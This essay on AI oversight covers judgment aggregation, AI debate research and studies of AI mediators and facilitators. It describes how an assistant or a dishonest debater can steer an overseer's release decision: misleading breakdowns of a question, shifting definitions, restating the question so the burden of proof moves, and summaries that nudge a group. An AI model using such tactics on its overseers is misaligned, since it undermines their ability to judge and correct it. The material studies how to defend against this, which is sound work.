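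Another response is to replace independence with a weaker condition. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, require only that when an agenda splits into logically unrelated parts, the group gets the same answers whether it treats the parts separately or together. Several non-dictatorial rules meet this condition, including the median rule, which picks the consistent set of answers that agrees most often with the members' answers. Under such a rule, an assistant can't change the verdict by adding unrelated questions, but it can still do so by reworking related ones. The median rule also doesn't settle the court's case, where it produces a three-way tie between the judges' positions.

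### Which questions are the basic ones

Under the premise-based procedure, someone has to choose the premises. In 1991 the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin, and whether the government should move too. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, turn this into a problem for a committee of three. One member wants to move both institutions, one only the parliament, and one only the government. The committee could vote on each institution separately. But the real parliament also considered a motion to keep the two together, and "Should they be in the same city?" can serve as a premise just as well, because the answers to any two of the three questions determine the answer to the third.

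| Basic questions | Majority answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move parliament? Move government? | Yes, yes | Both move |
| Move parliament? Same city? | Yes, no | Only parliament moves |
| Move government? Same city? | Yes, no | Only government moves |

Whoever picks the two questions can get any member's preferred arrangement. This can't happen if the rule is translation invariant, meaning that if someone translates every member's views into a new set of basic questions, the rule gives the same result as before, translated into those questions.

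Cariani and colleagues identify the rules that pass this test when the group's judgments must be complete. They assume that *n* voters face at least log₂(*n* + 2) basic propositions, which means at least three for a panel of three to six. This excludes some odd rules, such as one that adopts the only complete set of views that no member holds. Under this assumption, a translation-invariant rule must be what they call sectarian, meaning that it adopts one member's whole set of views and chooses that member based only on which members agree with each other about everything. For example, a group could adopt the most common complete set of views and break ties in favour of whoever comes first on a fixed list.

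Such a rule can't treat members equally, because when they all disagree, as they do over Berlin, the result depends on someone's place on the list. It also treats a member who shares nine of your ten opinions as no closer to you than one who shares none. And unless the rule is a dictatorship, members can sometimes gain by misreporting their views. A group therefore has to accept a dictator, strategic voting, or a fight over the framing before the vote.

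Equal treatment becomes possible again if the group may leave questions open. It can then return all the most popular sets of views, but in the Berlin case that means returning all three and deciding nothing. Cariani and colleagues want translation invariance only for groups that have no agreed way of choosing between equally good framings. A court may have one, because contract law sets out what a plaintiff must prove, but a panel asking whether to release an AI system usually doesn't.

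### Honest and strategic voters

The examples so far assume that everyone votes honestly. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) examines when members have a reason not to. Suppose the third judge in the contract case cares only that the defendant wins. Under the conclusion-based procedure, she can't do better than to vote honestly for the defendant. Under the premise-based procedure, voting honestly that there was a breach helps the plaintiff win, so she has a reason to deny the breach. The second judge would have the same reason to deny that there was a contract. The premise-based procedure is therefore easier to manipulate, although members who care about which reasons the group accepts, and not about the outcome, have no incentive to misreport their views.

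Dietrich and List find that if all the members care only about the outcome, the two procedures give identical judgments in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing her vote. In the contract case, the defendant then wins under either procedure. The choice of procedure can therefore change the verdict when judges answer each question sincerely, but not when they vote strategically for the result they want. Members of an overseer panel are supposed to answer sincerely, so the panel is open to this influence.

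Accuracy is another argument for voting on premises. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong about each premise, then under certain independence assumptions the premise-based procedure is more likely to reach the correct conclusion. Suppose three members are each right 80% of the time about each of two premises. If both premises are true, the panel accepts the conclusion about 80% of the time when it votes on the premises and about 70% of the time when it votes on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, however, the panel wrongly accepts the conclusion about 9% of the time when it votes on the premises and 7% when it votes on the conclusion. A panel that would much rather delay a safe system than release a dangerous one may therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion, although this leaves the group without any agreed reasons for its decision.

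### Votes on packages

A chair can also combine separate questions into one. Suppose five committee members consider three applications for tax reductions. Two members oppose all three. Each of the other three members supports a different pair. Each application has only two supporters, so it would fail on its own. But if the chair calls a single vote on the whole package, the three members who like most of it will approve it, and all the applications will pass, a result known as the Ostrogorski paradox.

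Alon, Falik and colleagues (2013), in *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation*, study a chair who can sort issues into as many packages as she likes. Members approve a package if they support at least half of the issues in it. In the worst case, finding a set of packages that gets everything approved is computationally hard. To see how often such a set exists, they assume that each member agrees with the chair on each issue with some fixed probability, independently of everything else. If that probability is at least one half and there are many issues, the chair can almost always win on all of them and can find the packages efficiently. If it is below one half and there are many members, the chair can almost never win on even one issue, unless the issues vastly outnumber the members.

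In this model, bundling can make an evenly divided committee look unanimous in the chair's favor, but it can't overcome general opposition. Real opinions aren't random, though, and the five committee members support only 40% of what they approve. If support is below 25%, the chair can't get everything approved, however the items are packaged.

Bundling several issues into one decision saves time. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis find in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* that bundling generally has positive outcomes for the group, although people lose the chance to express a view on each issue. Similarly, an overseer who approves an assistant's forty proposed changes with one click saves time but gives up the chance to judge each change separately.

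### One judge and five steps

Some of these problems also affect a person deciding alone. List describes someone who believes that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, and that if they should, compulsory national service is unjustifiable. The same person also believes that national service reduces youth crime, and that if it does, it is justifiable. Someone who starts with the beliefs about freedom can validly reason to rejecting national service. Starting with the beliefs about crime, the same person can also validly reason to accepting it, but then has to give up the belief that young people should be free to plan their lives.

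Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use this model to explain framing effects. A framing effect requires that a person's beliefs conflict in this way and that two presentations lead her to consider those beliefs in different orders. Logic can establish only the first condition, so Gold and List leave the second to psychologists.

Dividing a question can reverse a judge's verdict even when her opinion of each part is reasonable. Suppose an assistant divides the case for releasing a system into five steps, all of which must hold for the release to be safe. The judge thinks each step is 80% likely to be true, independently of the others, so she accepts them one by one and then accepts the conclusion. But the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so by her own estimates the conclusion is about twice as likely to be false as true.

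Her probabilities are coherent, but her conclusions become inconsistent if she accepts whatever she thinks more likely than not and ignores the remaining doubt. She will then accept each of the five steps and also accept that at least one of them fails, which she considers 67% likely. These six claims can't all be true, so List's theorem applies and the order of the questions can change her verdict. If the assistant starts with the steps, she approves the release. If it starts with the whole question, she says no, accepts the first four steps, and must then reject the fifth, although she thinks it 80% likely.

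She can avoid the error by carrying the probabilities forward and multiplying them. In principle, the number of steps then makes no difference, because splitting a step in two gives two probabilities whose product is the old one. In practice, this is hard to do well. If her estimate for each step should have been 0.7, the probability of the conclusion falls to 0.17, and if it should have been 0.9, it rises to 0.59. Her estimates may also change depending on how the question is divided, as experiments on unpacking have found. And simple multiplication is correct only for independent steps. If the five steps are either all true or all false, the probability of the conclusion could be as high as 0.8, but if they tend to exclude one another, it could be close to zero. She therefore has to estimate how likely each step is given that all the earlier ones hold.

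Adding up the doubts is cruder but doesn't require the steps to be independent. If she has a 2% doubt about each of five steps, the total is 10%, so the conclusion is at least 90% likely however the steps are related. But this method supports a confident conclusion only if she is nearly certain of every step. In an argument with thousands of steps, any of which could be flawed, nobody is likely to be certain enough of each one.

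Groups can protect themselves in a similar way by requiring more than a simple majority. According to Dietrich and List, a group rules out contradictions if it requires more than *n* − *n*/*z* votes to accept a claim, where *n* is the number of members and *z* is the size of the largest set of claims on the agenda that conflict only when all are taken together. With two premises and their conjunction, *z* is 3, and a panel of nine needs seven votes to accept a claim. With five premises and their conjunction, *z* is 6, and the panel needs eight votes. As an assistant divides the question more finely, the panel must come closer to unanimity and will more often reach no decision.

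The judge can also answer the whole question directly and compare her answer with what the steps imply. If she has accepted all five steps but thinks the release is probably unsafe, she knows that something needs rechecking. This only helps if her direct answer is at least somewhat reliable, and people often divide a question because they can't answer it as it stands. She must also be willing to reopen steps she has already accepted. If she treats those steps as settled, they decide the whole question, and asking it again at the end changes nothing.

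## The view that rules and rivals can contain the danger

Some questions are too large to judge whole, so an overseer has to divide them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on AI debate together at OpenAI, think rules and competition can make the division safer. A rival that knows as much as the assistant can attack a bad division, and well-designed rules can give the attack a good chance of succeeding.

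This view starts from the problem that overseers can't simply reward answers that look good. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson, which gives the physicist a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive if developers trained it on laypeople's ratings. Paying a second physicist for exposing the first one's mistakes changes that incentive.

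A rival may also find weak points that a human questioner would miss. Amplification relies on subquestions from people, but Irving and colleagues point out that people may be unable to think of subquestions that would expose a bad answer. In debate, the opponent chooses where to attack, and both debaters can be copies of one system, so neither is stronger. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Barnes described debate as close to the best anyone can expect. If humans don't favour the truth even slightly when the two sides are perfectly matched, she said, "it seems like we're kind of screwed overall."

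### How a limited judge can settle large questions

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about an idealised debate. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The algorithm represents a judge who can do careful but limited work. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

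On its own, such a judge can answer only the questions it can work out for itself, which make up the class P. If one helper proposes solutions, it can also settle questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed Sudoku grid. Two debaters take it further. Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge *H* reads both along with the question *q*. Alice can be sure of winning if

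∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that she can make some statement that wins whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). If the number of turns can grow as a power of the question's length, debate reaches the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play leads to the correct answer.

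For example, suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the state of a simulated machine after a million steps, and that state can be described on one page. Alice gives the final state and the halfway state, Bob says which half contains an error, and they keep halving as in the debate about counting primes. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Debate in this form can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could try every possible debate in turn and see who wins.

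The theorem assumes optimal play, in which each debater always makes the best available move. If Bob even once picks a half that contains no error, Alice can defend it truthfully down to the last step and win with a false answer. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly optimal play would also be honest, but they admit this is "far from a solid argument". They also worry that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, and a debater that returns to lying would then win for a while. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate usefully amplifies a judge's abilities only if those abilities start above some minimum.

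The theorem takes the question as given, and so does a more recent one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if debate can efficiently settle a question, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. If there are a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. But the debate begins with a fixed function that Alice, Bob and the judge all know. The newer theorem is about how much the judge must read to check an answer, so an overseer can't use it to tell whether she is checking the answer to the question she meant to ask.

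### OpenAI's debates about physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). Two people who understood the puzzle debated it before a judge who didn't. One defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer.

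Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with no more than ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target that high because they wanted dishonest answers to be at a fundamental disadvantage.

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. These debates didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In theory, the honest debater can focus on the flaw in the other side's argument until the judge sees it, but the dishonest debater could often evade this. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of an iceberg varied. Her opponent didn't want to answer, so he asked what she meant by "varying" and added a question of his own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections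 the debaters had dealt with, and the two sides often repeated the most compelling parts of their arguments.

Barnes told Filan that better reading comprehension might not solve this. A layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue, although the physicists can.

### True claims in a wrong breakdown

Barnes and colleagues also found that one debater could take control of the framework for approaching a question. They reported that the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework.

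The ice cube puzzle can illustrate this. Suppose a dishonest debater wants the judge to believe that the water level will fall. He divides the puzzle into two questions: whether part of the air bubble takes up room below the waterline, and whether the air escapes when the ice melts. The answer to both is yes, so the water seems bound to fall to fill the space the air has left. But these questions leave out the ice above the waterline, which also turns into water and fills that space. Thinking about weight works better. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, and melting releases only the almost weightless air, so the level barely changes.

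Because the dishonest debater's claims are true here, the honest debater has to convince the judge that they don't settle the question, which may take more words than the claims themselves. Barnes and colleagues noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack a compelling dishonest case than when she made a constructive argument.

This is strong evidence against relying on a rival alone. The honest debater understood the physics and wanted to expose her opponent, yet the way he divided the question could still mislead the judge. An assistant could mislead an overseer in the same way by dividing the release question into three kinds of test, all of which the system passed. But the team ran debates to find failures and then changed the rules, so the finding shows that this problem occurs, not how often. The participants in these debates also had few rules to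 help them.

### New rules for the debaters

The team's first fix was to have both debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, so that neither could set a framework before the other spoke. Each argument had two to four claims and, including the answer it supported, had to fit into 250 characters. Irving and colleagues had already suggested simultaneous moves to remove any advantage from going first or second, though they warned that the game might become noisier or harder for AI systems to learn.

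Each debater also builds a case and attacks the other's, so the honest debater no longer has to win by criticism alone. In the ice cube debate, she could open with the argument about weight, and the judge would see the two breakdowns side by side.

To stop evasion, the team made each round of the debate narrower than the last. After the opening arguments, each debater can object to the other's claims or the overall structure of the argument. The other side concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection then becomes the subject of a new round. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate, so a dishonest debater can't escape by returning to a more persuasive part of his case.

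Somebody still has to choose which objection to pursue. The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test hard. Later rules let a debater give up a small part of her score to make the choice. An honest debater who knows where the error is can do this several times, because she will win the points back when she exposes the error. A dishonest debater who keeps steering the debate towards claims that turn out to be true loses points each time.

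But narrowing the debate makes a misleading breakdown harder to attack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano explain that the honest debater has to pick one of her opponent's claims to pursue, and all of them may be correct. Their solution is to add a question to each round about which answer is better, given the questions and answers so far. If the claims are true but don't support the conclusion, the honest debater can make this the subject of the next round.

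At every other stage, the debaters also argue about which answer is better instead of whether a claim is true. Some claims, such as "The King of France is bald", are hard to call true or false because France has no king. An honest debater can respond with a more helpful answer.

### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

Short claims are often ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the numbers up to 10, where he claims five primes instead of four. He says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, which counts the number 5 twice.

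If the honest debater challenges the claim about the lower range, her opponent lists 2, 3 and 5. If she challenges the one about the upper range, he lists 5 and 7. Both claims are true if "between" includes the end points, but then the ranges overlap and he has counted 5 twice. If 5 belongs only to the lower range, the ranges don't overlap, but the upper one contains only one prime, 7. No single meaning of "between" makes his whole argument work, but he can choose whichever meaning supports the claim she is challenging.

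The honest debater could point out the problem here, but this was harder in a real debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with the air, or just the ice. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the total displacement stays the same. He could say he meant the ice alone when his opponent questioned whether displacement increased, and the ice with the air when she questioned whether the water would spill over. She had to explain this in very few words to a judge who didn't know the physics, and her explanations didn't work reliably.

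The team responded by defining a statement's meaning as what its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but a debate can take far too many turns for that. Cross-examination achieves much the same thing without the list. A debater picks an earlier statement and asks a copy of her opponent, from the moment he wrote it, a question of up to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. She can ask several times and show the judge whichever answer she likes.

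In the iceberg debate, she would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. There are three possibilities:

- If the copy usually says that it means only the ice, she attacks the conclusion, because water spills over only if the total displacement increases.
- If it usually says that it means the ice and the air, she attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
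- If it refuses to answer, she rephrases the question and, if necessary, shows the judge that her opponent is being evasive.

In the primes example, the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10. The debate then turns to whether that range contains two primes, and the dishonest debater loses. If the copy had included 5, she would have attacked the addition instead.

Cross-examination is easy with a language model, since developers can remove the later messages before asking the question. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team proposed other methods for them. In one, the players replay the debate from the relevant statement if an answer surprises the questioner. In another, which the team hadn't yet tried, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate also answers the question.

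Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but their impression comes from a few debates. The underlying idea of commitment has firmer evidence, from a much simpler game. Irving and colleagues gave two AI players a picture of a handwritten digit and let them take turns revealing single pixels to an AI judge that couldn't see the rest. One player argued for the correct digit and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong one. With four pixels, the honest player won 59.7% of the time if the liar could change its answer and 85.2% if the liar had to name its digit first. With six pixels, the figures were 74.4% and 88.9%. But neither player could lie about a pixel, and committing a liar to one of nine wrong digits is easier than committing a debater to the meaning of an argument.

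### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. The argument about the simulated machine requires each state to be short enough for the judge to read. If a full description would fill a library, Alice can give only a summary of the halfway state, and many states may fit it. Some of them could follow from the start and others could lead to the end she claims, even though none does both. If Bob attacks the first half, she can say she meant a state that follows from the start, and if he attacks the second half, she can say she meant one that leads to the end. This is the iceberg problem again, and Bob can't ask enough questions to rule out every interpretation.

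With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single digit of any state. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute. If such copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete record of the computation, which nobody has to write down or read. Bob can find the faulty step in that record and lead the debate to it, so the judge has to look at only a few digits. If the copies contradict one another, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

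This raises the bound from PSPACE to NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time. NEXP contains problems for which a correct "yes" may need an exponentially long proof. No judge could read such a proof, but *n* binary digits are enough to identify any one of 2ⁿ lines. Bob can point to a line that he thinks is wrong, and the judge can ask separate copies of Alice for that line and the lines it depends on. The copies must be independent, because otherwise Alice could invent each line to suit the question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formally defines cross-examination so that the copies can't communicate and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript.

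Both bounds assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob must be able to find one bad line among exponentially many. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that debaters with realistic limits can establish far less, roughly what one of them could prove in a written argument of manageable length. One reason is that an argument can be obfuscated, so that neither debater can locate its flaw.

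Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover part of what was lost. In their 2023 protocols, an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a liar with unlimited power, and people have to judge only a small, fixed number of steps. The protocols work for arguments that people could check in full given enough time. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, avoids obfuscated arguments but gives up counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists restoring counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem.

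### Testing the repairs on the release question

The table shows how each repair affects the four ways in which an assistant can influence the release decision.

| Repair | Restating | Choosing options | Dividing | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous openings | No effect | Each side can propose an option | Each side can offer a breakdown | Neither side goes first |
| Symmetric roles | No effect | No effect | The honest side can build a case | No effect |
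| Recursion on one claim | No effect | No effect | Can hide a bad breakdown | Prevents evasion, but someone must choose the next topic |
| Asking which answer is better | Helps if the judge looks beyond the question | Helps if a rival can add options | A rival can attack the breakdown | No effect |
| Defining a question by its asker's meaning | Fixes the meaning of the wording | No effect | No effect | Stops the meaning from shifting later |
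| Cross-examination | Helps only if the restatement is itself in dispute | No effect | Exposes breakdowns that rely on two meanings | Answers can't depend on later events |

The repairs help most when a question has been divided badly. If the system passed all three kinds of test, a rival can still point out, without disputing any of the results, that none of the tests covers long unsupervised tasks.

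The rival can do this even if the assistant designed the whole plan for answering the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She can write the plan for reviewing the evidence herself, or ask an AI system to write it and justify each step. If the AI system writes the plan, a second system can challenge the justification as well as the work.

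It is less clear what happens when the parts are sound and the dispute is about how much each one counts. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general. A rival can object to a grouping that gives risk too little weight, but the judge still has to decide how much risk matters.

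A rival can also restore a missing option if the debaters can choose their own answers, as in the vacation debate. The rival could counter "release now" by proposing the limited trial that the assistant left out. The rival can't do this if the overseer asks a yes-or-no question, or if someone else supplies the two answers, as in the reading experiments.

None of the six repairs changes the wording of the top-level question. Suppose the assistant has already turned "Should we release this system?" into "Is there evidence that the system is dangerous?" before the debate begins. The honest debater says there is no such evidence, and she wins because she is right. The rules have worked as intended, but the burden of proof has still moved. The judge is instructed to accept anything both debaters agree on, which makes this harder to notice. Two copies of the same system may also share the habit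 of rewording questions this way.

Asking judges which answer is better gives a rival debater a little room to raise what the question leaves out. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to reward the debater who "said the most useful true thing". A debater could then answer, "No, but nobody has tested it on long unsupervised tasks." Whether this wins depends on whether the judge will look beyond the question. A judge who does so also makes it easier for a dishonest debater to change the subject.

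The repair that comes closest to addressing the top-level question defines it by what its asker meant. Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer" to the physics debates, who says what the original puzzle means without seeing the debate or the answer. This stops debaters from reinterpreting the puzzle to suit their case. It doesn't help an overseer who has already accepted the assistant's restatement, because the definer would then explain the restated question.

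The physics debates couldn't test this, because the team looked for questions that clearly had one right answer once understood. When the team found a puzzle underspecified, with a reasonable case for another answer, it treated this as a defect to correct. The release question has the same defect, which allows a restatement to change the decision.

The same rules could protect the question if the debate began with the overseer's original words. She would give those words to both debaters and treat the assistant's restatement as a claim that the two questions are equivalent. A rival could then ask an earlier copy of the assistant what would follow if nobody had tested the system. The answer to the restated question would still favour release, so the copy would have to admit that the questions differ or defend releasing the system untested.

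Even then, the overseer has to know what her own question means. "Should we release this system?" leaves open how safe the system must be and who has to prove it. She may not have decided either point before someone asks her, and the way they ask may affect what she decides.

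## The view that guidance should be judged by where it leads

If an overseer first decides how safe a system must be when someone asks her, she has no earlier judgment for the question to distort. People who hold the third view accept that any wording and order will influence her, and they judge that influence by the conclusion it leads her to.

People who hold this view can compare the overseer's conclusion with the one that well-informed people would reach after a fair discussion, or they can ask people whose opinions an assistant has restated whether the restatement represents them. Suppose an assistant turns the question of whether to release a system into "Is there evidence that the system is dangerous?", and the overseer releases it. The assistant passes the first check if a panel that had heard every side, and had argued about who should carry the burden of proof, would also have released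 the system. If the panel would have waited, then on this view the assistant misled the overseer, even if its report was accurate.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) argue that influence isn't always harmful. A user who changes her mind because a language model explains the details of a complicated policy may be better off. People who disagree about the policy won't agree on which way a model should influence her, but they might agree on which processes for changing minds are legitimate.

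### How the Habermas Machine restates opinions

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind built to write statements a divided group can endorse. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five whose members never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

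1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
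6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the group ranks these too.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

In a comparison that left out the critiques, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions.

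The process also changed people's views. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions, so reading those opinions doesn't by itself explain the mediation's effect. Someone who equates control of the agenda with control of the outcome could take the eight-point rise as a measure of the mediator's power.

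The researchers looked for signs that the machine abused this power. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Even so, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in only 20 to 26%. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, opinion shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no significant link between the side that the machine's statements favoured and the side that groups moved towards.

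That test places each statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". A statement in the middle could still present prison policy as a matter of cost instead of justice, and the test would not detect it. The machine also had no influence over the question. The researchers generated about 5,500 questions with a language model and vetted them to avoid provoking offensive comments. The experiments therefore concern an assistant that restates people's answers, and provide little evidence about one that restates their questions.

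### Fair counting and unfair drafting

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, by several of the same researchers, examines separately how the machine drafts statements, predicts rankings and counts them. Counting is the easiest part to make fair. For instance, the machine's voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting their supporters' votes. Predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The drafting stage checked for exact duplicates but had no other way to ensure that the candidate statements varied. This gives the model control of the agenda, although participants can use their critiques to ask for what is missing.

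Large groups are also difficult because a statement that has to satisfy a thousand people may be almost empty and is hard to check against all their opinions. The researchers suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages, so that people could inspect the statements at every stage. But the seating can affect the result. A group of 150 residents who share a view would be a minority of one or two at every table if the organisers spread them evenly, but a majority at 25 tables if the organisers seated them six to a table.

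Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a more basic objection in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. After a majority vote, the losers can see how the votes produced the result, which gives them a reason to accept it. When a language model writes a consensus statement, no explicit rule leads from the opinions to the text, and a second run might produce a different text. The people the statement disfavours can't inspect the decision or rule out a bias in the model.

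The objection applies only in part to the Habermas Machine, because participants rank the final statements themselves under a known voting rule. It applies fully to the drafting and to the predictions that determine which drafts people see.

Lazar and Manuali also suspect that some generated statements win approval because they are vague enough to hide disagreement. A panel divided over a release might unanimously endorse "We should release the system once we are satisfied that it is safe." The members would still disagree about what evidence should satisfy them, and a manager could take the statement as permission to release the system.

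### Approval does not rule out steering

An experiment with real money shows that people can approve of a process that has steered them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three five minutes to discuss how to divide donations among charities. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people took part in discussions with and without an AI facilitator. The two versions of the facilitator didn't significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but they changed where the money went. Compared with discussions without a facilitator, average allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with one version and 3.8 points lower with the other. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them in summaries.

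Participants nevertheless preferred the facilitated discussions and reported more trust in the process. Many praised the facilitator for including everyone, although the facilitator made no difference to how equally people took part. Parisi and colleagues describe their analysis of steering as exploratory, and they compared nine charities, so the exact size of the shifts is uncertain. But the study gives a good reason not to treat approval as proof that guidance is neutral, because participants can tell whether a summary mentions their proposals but not what the group would have decided without the summary.

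Participants may also approve of a summary that leaves other people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and used them to test 18 language models as summarisers. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. An overseer may not be able to rely on a general-purpose model to check for this, because such models' ratings of summaries correlated only weakly with people's, never above 0.4. A small model the researchers trained on human ratings did better, at about 0.48.

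### When there is a right answer

Guidance is easier to judge when someone knows the right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member saw only part of the candidates' records, and each part made a different candidate look best, so members had to share what they knew. Some groups had an AI facilitator that did not know which candidate was best. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

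All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of groups without one. When the facilitator addressed the whole group, members also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average instead of 1.7. This is strong evidence for the third view, because the facilitator influenced the discussion and the groups made better decisions. But the experimenters had told everyone that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and an overseer deciding on a release has no such definition of the best choice.

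### Comparing assistants with deliberative polls

For questions without a known answer, Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers then survey them again. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how informed discussion would change the public's views.

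Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned about three-quarters of them to discuss one of the topics with one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rest talked to a model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

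People who discussed the topics changed their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, by an average of 0.94 points for the political proposals and 1.30 for the chatbot proposals. Some of this is noise, since people rarely answer the same question identically twice. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), and there was no evidence of it among people who had talked about travel. The p-values don't measure how closely the changes matched. The paper shows the size of the correlations only in charts, and Hewitt and colleagues note that noise in both sets of data probably makes them look weaker than they are.

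The spread of opinion narrowed in the polls but not after the conversations with AI models. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was almost unchanged, at +0.03, after the conversations. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. This may be because the models told people what they wanted to hear, but the study didn't test that explanation.

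Two groups can show the same average change even when their members move in different ways. Suppose ten people take part in a poll and each moves half a point towards a proposal. Ten others talk to an assistant, and five move three points towards it while five move two points away. The average change is half a point in both groups, but the assistant has driven its users apart.

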